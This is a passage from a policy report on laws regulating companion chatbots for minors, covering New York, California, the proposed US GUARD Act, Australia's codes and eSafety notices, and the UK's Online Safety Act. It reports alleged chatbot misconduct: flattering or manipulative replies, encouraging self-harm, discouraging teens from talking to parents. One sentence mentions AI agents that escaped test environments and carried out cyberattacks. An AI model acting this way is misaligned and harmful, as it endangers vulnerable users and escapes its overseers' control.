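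Vagueness is a more serious problem. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be giving encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the memory rule may stop the chatbot from using what it remembers to warn her, because the text has no exception for safety.

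The ban also applies to an output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single bad sentence may violate it. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce one. If a model produced one such sentence per thousand conversations, a million conversations with children would contain a thousand violations, and the maximum penalty of $25,000 each would total $25 million. A court might well award far less, but the attorney general would have great discretion over whom to pursue.

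Only the attorney general can sue, although the bill as introduced would have let users do so, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. A court can order a company to return money, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

### California's risk assessments and audits

California's second law, SB 1119, leaves more of the design to companies but requires them to document it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app, encouraged him.

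GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also either establish each user's age through a signal from their operating system or app store, with a fallback if that fails, or give all users the protections for children.

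For a child's account, memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default. Sessions are limited to one hour, and total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits are guesses, but they will affect many more children than a reminder every three hours.

The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Several overlap with New York's list, such as claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest and praising a child excessively. Others include asking for purchases to maintain the relationship and suggesting the child needs to return often. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent with a linked account, where that is safe for the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

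An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The full report stays confidential, but the attorney general gets a summary and the public gets a shorter one.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI, whose product prompted the first of these lawsuits, would be exempt because it would earn only about $64 million a year even if every month matched its best. The audits will at first cover mainly large general-purpose providers, not the smaller specialist apps whose business depends on users' attachment.

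SB 1119's timetable also leaves a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date, so under California's usual rule those duties lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. During those months the law won't require even the three-hour reminder for children. The gap may be a drafting mistake.

For violations of the duties to children, SB 1119 offers a weaker private remedy than SB 243 did. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but the bill sets no $1,000 minimum for damages, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

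| Law | Who can sue | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Attorney general | Penalty of up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents | Penalty per child of up to $5,000 for negligence or $15,000 for intent; actual damages to a harmed child |
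| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | Penalty of up to $25,000 per violation; damages |

### A chatbot that says "I missed you"

A 15-year-old opens a companion app after three days away, and her character greets her with "I missed you."

California's SB 243 allows this greeting, even if the company knows that the user is a minor. The company must then tell her that she is talking to an AI, remind her every three hours and protect her from sexual content, and the greeting breaches none of these duties. It also wouldn't make a reasonable person think that a character labelled as AI was human. If the greeting made her feel guilty and she stayed up late talking, she would have no claim under SB 243, but she could still sue for negligence, as Megan Garcia did.

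The same greeting becomes unlawful in New York on 1 January 2027. It would violate S9051B in two separate ways, by suggesting that the chatbot feels human emotion and by implying a personal relationship. It is probably an emotional appeal as well. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that the user had asked "Did you miss me?", because the bans on claiming emotions and relationships have no exception for prompted replies.

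The greeting would have been lawful if a reasonable age check had wrongly classified her as an adult, but it would still be illegal if she had only typed a false date of birth, because the company couldn't rely on that.

"Welcome back" would be safe in either case, but adding "are you still upset about your mother?" would not be safe with a known minor, because it brings up the minor's feelings unprompted and uses something personal from an earlier session.

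From July 2027, California's new law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from telling children that they have emotions. An app designed to greet children with such claims would clearly violate the law, but an app that made one once, despite careful testing, might not.

### Eight states against OpenAI

States can also act against chatbots without a companion chatbot law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts under general consumer protection laws (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office had filed the first state suit against the company in June.

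Five of the eight states have none of the twelve companion laws, and the laws in the other three, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, don't take effect until 2027. All eight could use consumer law immediately, and it doesn't require a court to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

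Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want courts to restrict self-improving AI models, a demand that has little to do with emotional dependence and could make the cases slower and harder to settle.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but Common Sense Media tested it and said in October that some of the protections didn't work as intended. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend, and Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether the company knows which users are teenagers.

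The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Such a case depends heavily on whether the company told the truth. States can use one to punish OpenAI for exaggerating ChatGPT's safety, but this approach works less well against a company that makes few promises. A victory would also bind only OpenAI, while a statute would cover its competitors too.

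### The argument about a patchwork

Companies that operate nationally complain that they could face fifty different sets of rules. LaCasse reports growing concern about a "legal patchwork". OpenAI responded to the eight suits by calling for policies that apply to the whole industry. Some critics also oppose the content of the laws. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, compared fears of addictive companions with earlier fears about television and video games, though it accepted that gambling-like rewards exploit children. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, told New York that S9051B could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, according to Brinsa.

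The states reply that they can't wait for Congress. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both Californian laws, said in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that the state was "filling the regulatory void". Alabama's attorney general made the same argument about a security incident at OpenAI, saying in his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that "states have to act to protect their consumers". Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that governors do acknowledge the federal government's greater powers.

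The complaint seems overstated for the basic duties. A company could meet most of the disclosure and crisis rules by following the strictest version everywhere. Showing New York's notice to someone in Ohio is not a great burden.

The second wave of laws causes more trouble because some requirements conflict. Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. If a child does so on two successive days, the software has to connect the two conversations. New York's memory rule appears to forbid that, although the state's first law requires reasonable efforts to address suicidal thoughts. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory. New York's attorney general can write rules under S9051B and could try to resolve the conflict that way, but an amendment would be safer.

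### Challenges in court

No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026, but related cases could still affect these laws. In November, the technology trade group NetChoice sued on free speech grounds to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*, 2026). S9051B takes its approved age checks from that act. If NetChoice won, S9051B's own fallback rules on age assurance would remain, but a company could use the same arguments against them.

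NetChoice is also challenging New York's law requiring mental health warnings on social media, arguing that it forces companies "to speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. A notice that a chatbot isn't human states a plain fact, so it should be easier to defend. California's required statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is closer to the New York and Colorado warnings.

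The federal government may also challenge these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, but the order can't override those laws as an act of Congress could.

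## Federal inquiries and the proposed ban for minors in the United States

Congress has passed no law on companion chatbots, although a Senate committee voted unanimously in April 2026 to ban them for minors. Federal action has consisted mainly of demands for information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national agency for consumer protection and competition, issued the first in September 2025.

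### The FTC's information orders

The FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel companies to answer questions for a broad study with no specific law enforcement purpose.

The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Most of these companies run large platforms or general-purpose chatbots rather than specialist companion apps. Of the six apps in the farewell tests described earlier, only Character.AI belongs to a company that received an order, although PolyBuzz, Talkie and Replika all produced manipulative replies more often than Character.AI did.

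The FTC (2025) asked how each company makes money from engagement, develops and approves characters, and checks for harm before and after release. It also asked what the companies tell parents, how they enforce age limits, and how they use or share what people disclose in conversation.

The companies' answers to the FTC could provide information that outside researchers can't get, but a company can report only what it has measured. If it never tracked signs of emotional dependence among its teenage users, the FTC would learn that it hadn't, but still wouldn't know how many of them were dependent.

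The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet, and twelve states have already passed laws without them. A similar FTC study of nine social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot findings would appear in mid-2029.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate, broader investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the case that summer, amid concern about AI agents that escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Unlike the 2025 study, this is a law enforcement matter. Officials are looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which can lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms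 Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October. The FTC has not described the conduct it is examining, so companion features could be part of the case, but nothing public suggests that they are.

### What the GUARD Act would do

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act on 28 October 2025 with nineteen cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a substantially amended version 22–0 on 30 April 2026. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), contains both texts.

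| Provision | As introduced | As approved by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot a companion | What its maker designed it to encourage | How it behaves towards the user |
| Whose age companies must verify | Users of nearly all chatbots | Users of companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Sexual content offence | Posing a risk of inducing minors to take part | Engaging minors in it or giving them such material |
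| Suicide and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing it, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Under the approved definition, an AI companion simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection or attachment, engage in interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user", or keep up a persistent persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

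The new definition could well include a general-purpose chatbot that a sixteen-year-old talks to every night about her day. Its maker could have said under the original definition that it had designed an assistant, but under the new one, her disclosures and the chatbot's sympathetic replies might be enough to make it a companion. The text is unclear about whether a product that acts as a companion in some conversations counts as one for all users. If so, the company would have to verify every user's age or offer a less sympathetic version to those who haven't proved that they are adults.

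Under the proposed ban, if an age check shows that someone is under 18, the company must deny that person access to every AI companion it offers to the public. The ban makes no exception for parental consent.

Each companion user would need an account and proof that they are an adult. A company could accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, an operating system or an app store that has checked such a document. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but a typed date of birth would not be enough. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the check. They would also have to repeat the check periodically. The text does not require users to prove their age every time they talk to a companion, although The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would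 bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that it would.

The disclosure rules cover users of every age and all chatbots except those limited to a narrow purpose. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI, and it could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It would also have to state, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. This last notice would fit poorly on a wellness app meant to support users' mental health.

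Two new crimes would apply to the same broad group of chatbots. A company would commit an offence if it made a chatbot public while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct or gave them sexually explicit material. The other offence would cover chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000. Breaking the rules on age, access or disclosure would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount per violation, so 22 violations at the maximum would cost more than Character.AI earned in its best month. Only the US attorney general could seek these penalties, but state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation.

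Unlike all twelve state laws, the bill does not require a crisis protocol. It also would not stop a character from pleading with an adult who wants to stop talking, and it gives injured users no private right of action.

The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May 2026. The legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor lists no floor vote, and none seems to have taken place by early December. Representatives Blake Moore, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

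### The case for a ban and the objections to it

The sponsors rely mainly on individual cases. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. Medill (2026), a journalism school's news service, reported that Hawley shared families' accounts and then said, "This has got to stop." The bill's findings add that companions can exploit minors' developmental vulnerabilities and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm.

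In *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, Duball reports that Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued that AI is developing faster than social media did and leaves Congress less time to control it. That is a reasonable argument for acting before the research is complete. But without trials on minors, the findings can only describe dangers seen in particular cases, and nobody knows how common those dangers are.

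Critics object most often to the bill's breadth. Civil liberties groups told The Record that it could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that companies facing large penalties "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely. Hawley replied that the bill does not ban chatbots for minors and that companies could still offer age-appropriate ones for learning and leisure. The bill's exemption for narrow-purpose bots addresses the concern about customer service. The concern about homework is harder to resolve, because pupils often use general-purpose chatbots, and one that comforts a pupil over a bad mark might count as a companion. Congress could delete the phrase about emotional disclosures, but the law would then miss many of the chatbots teenagers confide in.

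Age checks also create a privacy risk for adults. Amy Bos of NetChoice warned that companies would store sensitive data in "honeypots ripe for cybercriminals to exploit", as Roll Call reported. The bill would limit this risk by allowing companies to collect only the age data they need, requiring them to encrypt it in transit, and banning them from selling or sharing it. If an app store checked ages instead, users might not have to show a passport to a companion company. However, companies could keep the data for as long as they needed it to comply with the law, and the repeated checks give them a reason to do so. New York's second law is stricter because it generally requires companies to delete the data straight after the check.

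ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* objects that the ban would give parents no say, even though one 16-year-old may be far more mature than another. Supporters can answer that a parent who consents to an app cannot supervise what its characters say late at night. This answer is more persuasive when the child is 13 than when the child is 17. The European Parliament's proposal handles the objection better because it allows for parental consent.

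ITIF also argues that minors would lose a source of advice, emotional support and practice in social skills. The surveys and Reddit posts described earlier support this claim for some teenagers. Moore, the House sponsor, expects a ban to steer minors towards spending time with people in person. Minors could still use chatbots that give advice without simulating a relationship, though a lonely fifteen-year-old might not find those an adequate substitute.

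### Rival bills

Other members of Congress would rather regulate how chatbots interact with children than ban children from using them. The House passed the KIDS Act package by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It includes the SAFE Bots Act. In March, Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported that this act would require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to advise children to take a break after three hours. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

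Three Senate bills would do more to change the product:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create national rules on safety, privacy and parental control. It responds to concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
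- The Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from using minors' data to profile them or train algorithms. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

These bills fit the recommendations in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), which calls for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of blanket bans. This approach is difficult because few harms to minors are well documented. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, suggests that Congress could fund long-term studies of chatbot users. Such studies would cost little and could begin before there is agreement on a ban.

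### Whether the First Amendment allows an age limit

If Congress passes the GUARD Act, a trade group will almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that it is. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they are interactive services that respond to individual users. But in 2011 the Supreme Court gave video games full protection and rejected the argument that their interactivity justified less.

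Software has no constitutional rights, so the speech would have to belong to a person or a company. The company has a claim because it trains the model and writes the instructions that shape each character. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that this protection might weaken if the platform left the choices to an AI. Users also have a claim, because some of them write the characters and the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech. A company challenging the ban may be safest relying on its users' right to receive speech, since that argument depends less on showing that a human chose each sentence.

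If the output is protected speech, the result depends largely on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. Courts apply this test to laws that target speech for its content, and usually strike them down. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The law does not have to be the least restrictive option.

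The main precedent on online age checks is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Applying intermediate scrutiny, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires a website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. It reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene to them, and may enforce that limit by ordinary means such as requiring proof of age. It therefore considered the burden on adults only incidental.

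Most companion conversations don't fit the start of that argument because they aren't obscene. A character might, for example, tell a 15-year-old "I missed you." Minors also have speech rights, and in the 2011 case the Court struck down California's ban on selling them violent video games. It held that a legislature cannot create a new category of forbidden speech for children just because it considers the speech harmful. The Court also dismissed the research on violent games because it showed correlation without proving cause, and there is less research on minors and companions.

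Legal commentators disagree about how far *Paxton* reaches. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that its reasoning extends well beyond obscenity, while Calvert (2025), a free speech scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the decision is narrow. The narrow reading fits the Court's reasoning better, though the same six justices could still extend the ruling.

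The government's best argument for intermediate scrutiny is that the GUARD Act regulates a product function, the simulation of a relationship, whatever the conversation is about. But a chatbot simulates a relationship in words, and the bill's definition refers to responses "suggesting affection or attachment", which looks like a rule about content. If a court applied strict scrutiny, challengers would point to less restrictive options such as parental controls, California's default limits for children, or a ban on particular manipulative replies. The trial judge in *Paxton*, who applied strict scrutiny, ruled against Texas partly because parents could install filtering software. The ban on companions would probably fail strict scrutiny but would have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

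Other parts of the bill are safer from legal challenge. The offence of giving minors sexual material is close to what the Court allowed in *Paxton*, at least where the material is obscene to them. The notice that a chatbot is an AI should also be easier to defend than the health warnings in the Texas law. A trial court ruled against those warnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. That part of the ruling never reached the Supreme Court. The committee also added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

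### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can pre-empt state laws, or override them with a federal law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told officials to draft a law that would pre-empt state AI laws but leave state child safety protections in place. That exception applies only to the proposed law, so the Justice Department task force created by the same order could still sue a state over a companion chatbot law.

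In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development. A rule about how a chatbot may talk to a child seems to fall outside that description, but California's requirement to assess risks before releasing a chatbot is less clearly outside it.

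That month, the White House offered to support federal online safety and age verification laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Children in states without a companion AI law could gain from such a deal, but those in New York and California could lose stronger protections unless Congress exempted those states' laws.

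The House left that bargain out of the KIDS Act, which omits pre-emption of state AI laws, Politico reported. The act's own pre-emption clause, which covers children's online safety, overrides only weaker state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. Representative Pallone's office calls the act "a floor, not the ceiling" and says the clause is also meant to protect current lawsuits against chatbot providers. But Senator Maria Cantwell said the language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). If Congress wants families to keep the right to sue, stating this plainly in the act would be safer than relying on its sponsors' intentions.

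The GUARD Act would preserve any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. It is unclear whether California's second law would qualify, because it lets children use companions within limits, while the GUARD Act would exclude them. A company could obey both laws by excluding children, but it would still have to provide a crisis protocol for adults in California, which the federal bill does not require. ITIF sees the preservation of state laws as a flaw because companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

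## Online safety regulation in Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia and the United Kingdom each had an Online Safety Act, and a regulator to enforce it, before companion chatbots became a political issue. Australia passed its Act in 2021 and the UK in 2023, when legislators in both countries were thinking mainly of social media, pornography and illegal material. The Australian Act is worded broadly enough to cover companion chatbots, but the British Act covers only some of them, and ministers spent much of 2026 trying to extend it.

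### Australia's industry codes

Under the Australian Act, industry bodies draft codes of practice for their own part of the internet. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registers a code if she finds it adequate, and her office, eSafety, can then enforce it. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* presents this as an advantage because the rules reflect what the technology industry considers proportionate and feasible. This process also gives companies considerable influence over their own obligations.

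Inman Grant registered the last of these codes in September 2025. She was concerned by "a recent proliferation" of unregulated companion chatbots, some of which had allegedly had sexually explicit conversations with children, according to Information Age's *Australians to face age checks on porn sites from March*. She could regulate them under the existing Act because one of its broad categories, "designated internet services", covers most websites and apps that don't fit another category.

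The codes for search engines, internet providers and hosting companies took effect on 27 December 2025, and the rest, including the rules for companion chatbots, took effect on 9 March 2026 (eSafety, *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*). They restrict minors' access to pornography, high-impact violence, and instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Australia's classification scheme already reserves such material for adults. The codes deal mostly with images and videos but also apply to AI-generated material and companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026).

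To comply, a companion provider must either stop its chatbot from generating the restricted material or use age assurance so that only adults can access it. The age assurance method must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and eSafety has long said that asking users to state their age is not enough. The provider must also offer crisis and mental health information.

Since March 2026, a romantic companion app in Australia that discusses sex can no longer rely on users' claims to be 18. The company must check their ages or remove the sexual content. If it removes the content, the codes don't require age checks, so a 12-year-old could use the app every evening, and the character could tell her that it gets lonely when she leaves.

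If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. A company that ignores the direction risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), which eSafety must seek in the Federal Court. A week before the deadline, a review found that more than half of the AI services examined had made no public commitment to meet it, according to a Reuters report cited in *After Social Media, Australia Vows Crackdown On AI Services* (Sen, 2026). Companies can comply without announcing it, so this figure probably overstates how many were unprepared.

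### The notices to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, while the industry was still preparing for the codes, eSafety sent legal notices to Character Technologies, Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes Nomi. It issued them under a separate part of the Act, the Basic Online Safety Expectations. The notices require the companies to answer questions about how they meet the expectations, although the expectations themselves are not enforceable. A company that refuses could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

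eSafety asked how the companies checked ages, enforced their terms of service and staffed their safety teams. It also asked about the models behind each service, the data used to train them, and any tools for catching dangerous messages from users or dangerous replies. The answers covered July to September 2025, and eSafety published *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* in March 2026.

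None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store ratings, on users' own statements about their age, or on both. The companies differed more in how they handled users in distress:

| Company | Trust and safety staff | Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Yes | Age assurance in Australia; no open-ended chat for minors |
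| Chai | 6.5 | No | No free chat in Australia |
| Nomi | None dedicated (7 staff in all) | No | Promised further age assurance |
| Chub AI | None | No | Withdrew from Australia |

Character.AI had only one safety worker for about every 540,000 of the 20 million monthly users it once reported. Chub AI didn't check users' messages for self-harm on any of its models. Before Chub AI left Australia, users there who searched for some characters saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and suggesting that they "use a VPN".

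Some answers went beyond child safety. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all said they used people's conversations to fine-tune their models, a practice the Garante is still examining at Replika. None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, software that classifies the mood of a text, to detect when a conversation was becoming troubling. Chai said it deliberately avoided the technique because it doesn't suit fictional storytelling, where a sad scene may not reflect the user's mood. This objection is reasonable, but companies still need to recognise when the user is actually sad.

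These answers are the companies' own accounts, and eSafety did not test them. At least one seems to conflict with the regulator's finding. Chai said that when a user expressed an intention to self-harm, a separate model replied with "resources and de-escalation", yet eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help. An inspector could have checked this quickly with a test account. The report also gives two different figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no check on self-harm in their replies, 17% in the main text and 83% in the chart description.

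Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi two. These counts are weak evidence of which app was safest, because Character.AI had far more users and more staff to confirm reports.

### What changed afterwards

In its press release, eSafety says Chub AI withdrew following the notices. However, according to the transparency report, Chub blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, fifteen days before the notices went out. If that date is correct, the notice can't have prompted the withdrawal, though earlier contact with the regulator or the newly registered codes may have.

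The other changes are also hard to attribute to the notices. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australians in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for minors there, but it was already restricting minors' chats under pressure from American lawsuits and regulators. Chai told eSafety that it no longer gave Australians free access as of 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect, so the codes are a more likely reason than the notices. Requiring a subscription will keep out some children, but it is a poor age check because children can use a parent's card and adults who cannot afford to subscribe lose access.

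The report and press release mention no penalty against any of the four companies. The companies made the changes themselves, before eSafety had taken any of them to court.

Along with the companies' answers, eSafety published early results from a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8%, or about 200,000 children nationally, had used a companion. Of those who had used either kind, 22% had chatted about feelings or personal challenges. That is about 17% of all the children surveyed, about twice the share who had used a companion. The survey supports applying the Australian codes to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, as they now do.

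A bill before the Australian Parliament would address emotional dependence, which the notices and codes do not. The Digital Duty of Care bill would ban chatbots that seek to establish "emotional intimacy" with users, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'*. It passed the House of Representatives on 28 October 2026, and the government hoped to get it through the Senate before the end of the year. Critics called it an "Orwellian" system of censorship. If the law defined intimacy loosely, it might cover a general-purpose chatbot that comforts someone after a funeral.

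### Why the British Act covers some chatbots and not others

The British Act grew out of a government white paper on online harms published in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. It was written with social networks in mind, where one person posts something and another comes across it. The Act therefore imposes most of its duties on "user-to-user" services, which let people share content with one another, and on search services. It also requires services that publish pornography to check users' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

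A private conversation with a chatbot fits badly into this scheme because it involves only one user. The chatbot is the company's software, and no other user sees its replies. According to Ofcom's guidance *AI chatbots and online regulation* (December 2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

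Ofcom explained in an open letter of November 2024 that an app is a user-to-user service if people can create chatbot characters on it and share them with other users, a position that DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024) summarises. The characters' replies count as user-generated content, even though a language model writes them. The company must reduce the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the app, protect them from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom sent the letter after users of one platform had made "virtual clones" of two dead teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, according to the text published by the DRCF, a forum of British regulators.

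Under the UK's Online Safety Act, whether a general-purpose chatbot's answer is covered can depend on where the answer comes from. If a girl asks how little she can eat without fainting and the chatbot searches several websites for the answer, it is acting as a search service, and its provider has duties to protect her. If the chatbot gives the same answer from what the model learned in training, the answer may fall outside the Act, and she has no easy way of knowing which happened. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, has said that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupy a grey area and that the regulator judges them case by case, MLex reported.

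Finally, suppose she uses a closed companion. The company wrote its only character, users can't share anything, and the software neither searches the web nor makes pornography. It could give her the same dangerous advice about food, and Ofcom would have no power under the Act to intervene. If the companion could generate pornographic images, video or audio, the company would have to check her age by a highly effective method. Ofcom's list of these formats doesn't include text, so the duty appears not to cover written sexual role-play with a child, although much companion use takes this form.

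On this reading, a company could avoid most of the Act by removing its character library. It would lose a popular feature, but the Act would give it a reason to drop characters that other people can inspect in favour of private conversations. None of the three products would break the Act just by telling the girl that it had missed her.

### Ofcom's investigations

In January 2026, Ofcom opened investigations into two AI services (Mondaq, *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*). One concerns Novi Ltd, which runs the companion service Joi.com. In late 2025, Joi.com had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK (SCL, *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*). Ofcom is investigating whether Novi used adequate age checks to keep children away from pornography, which it can do without assessing how the characters affect users' emotions. Ofcom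 doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

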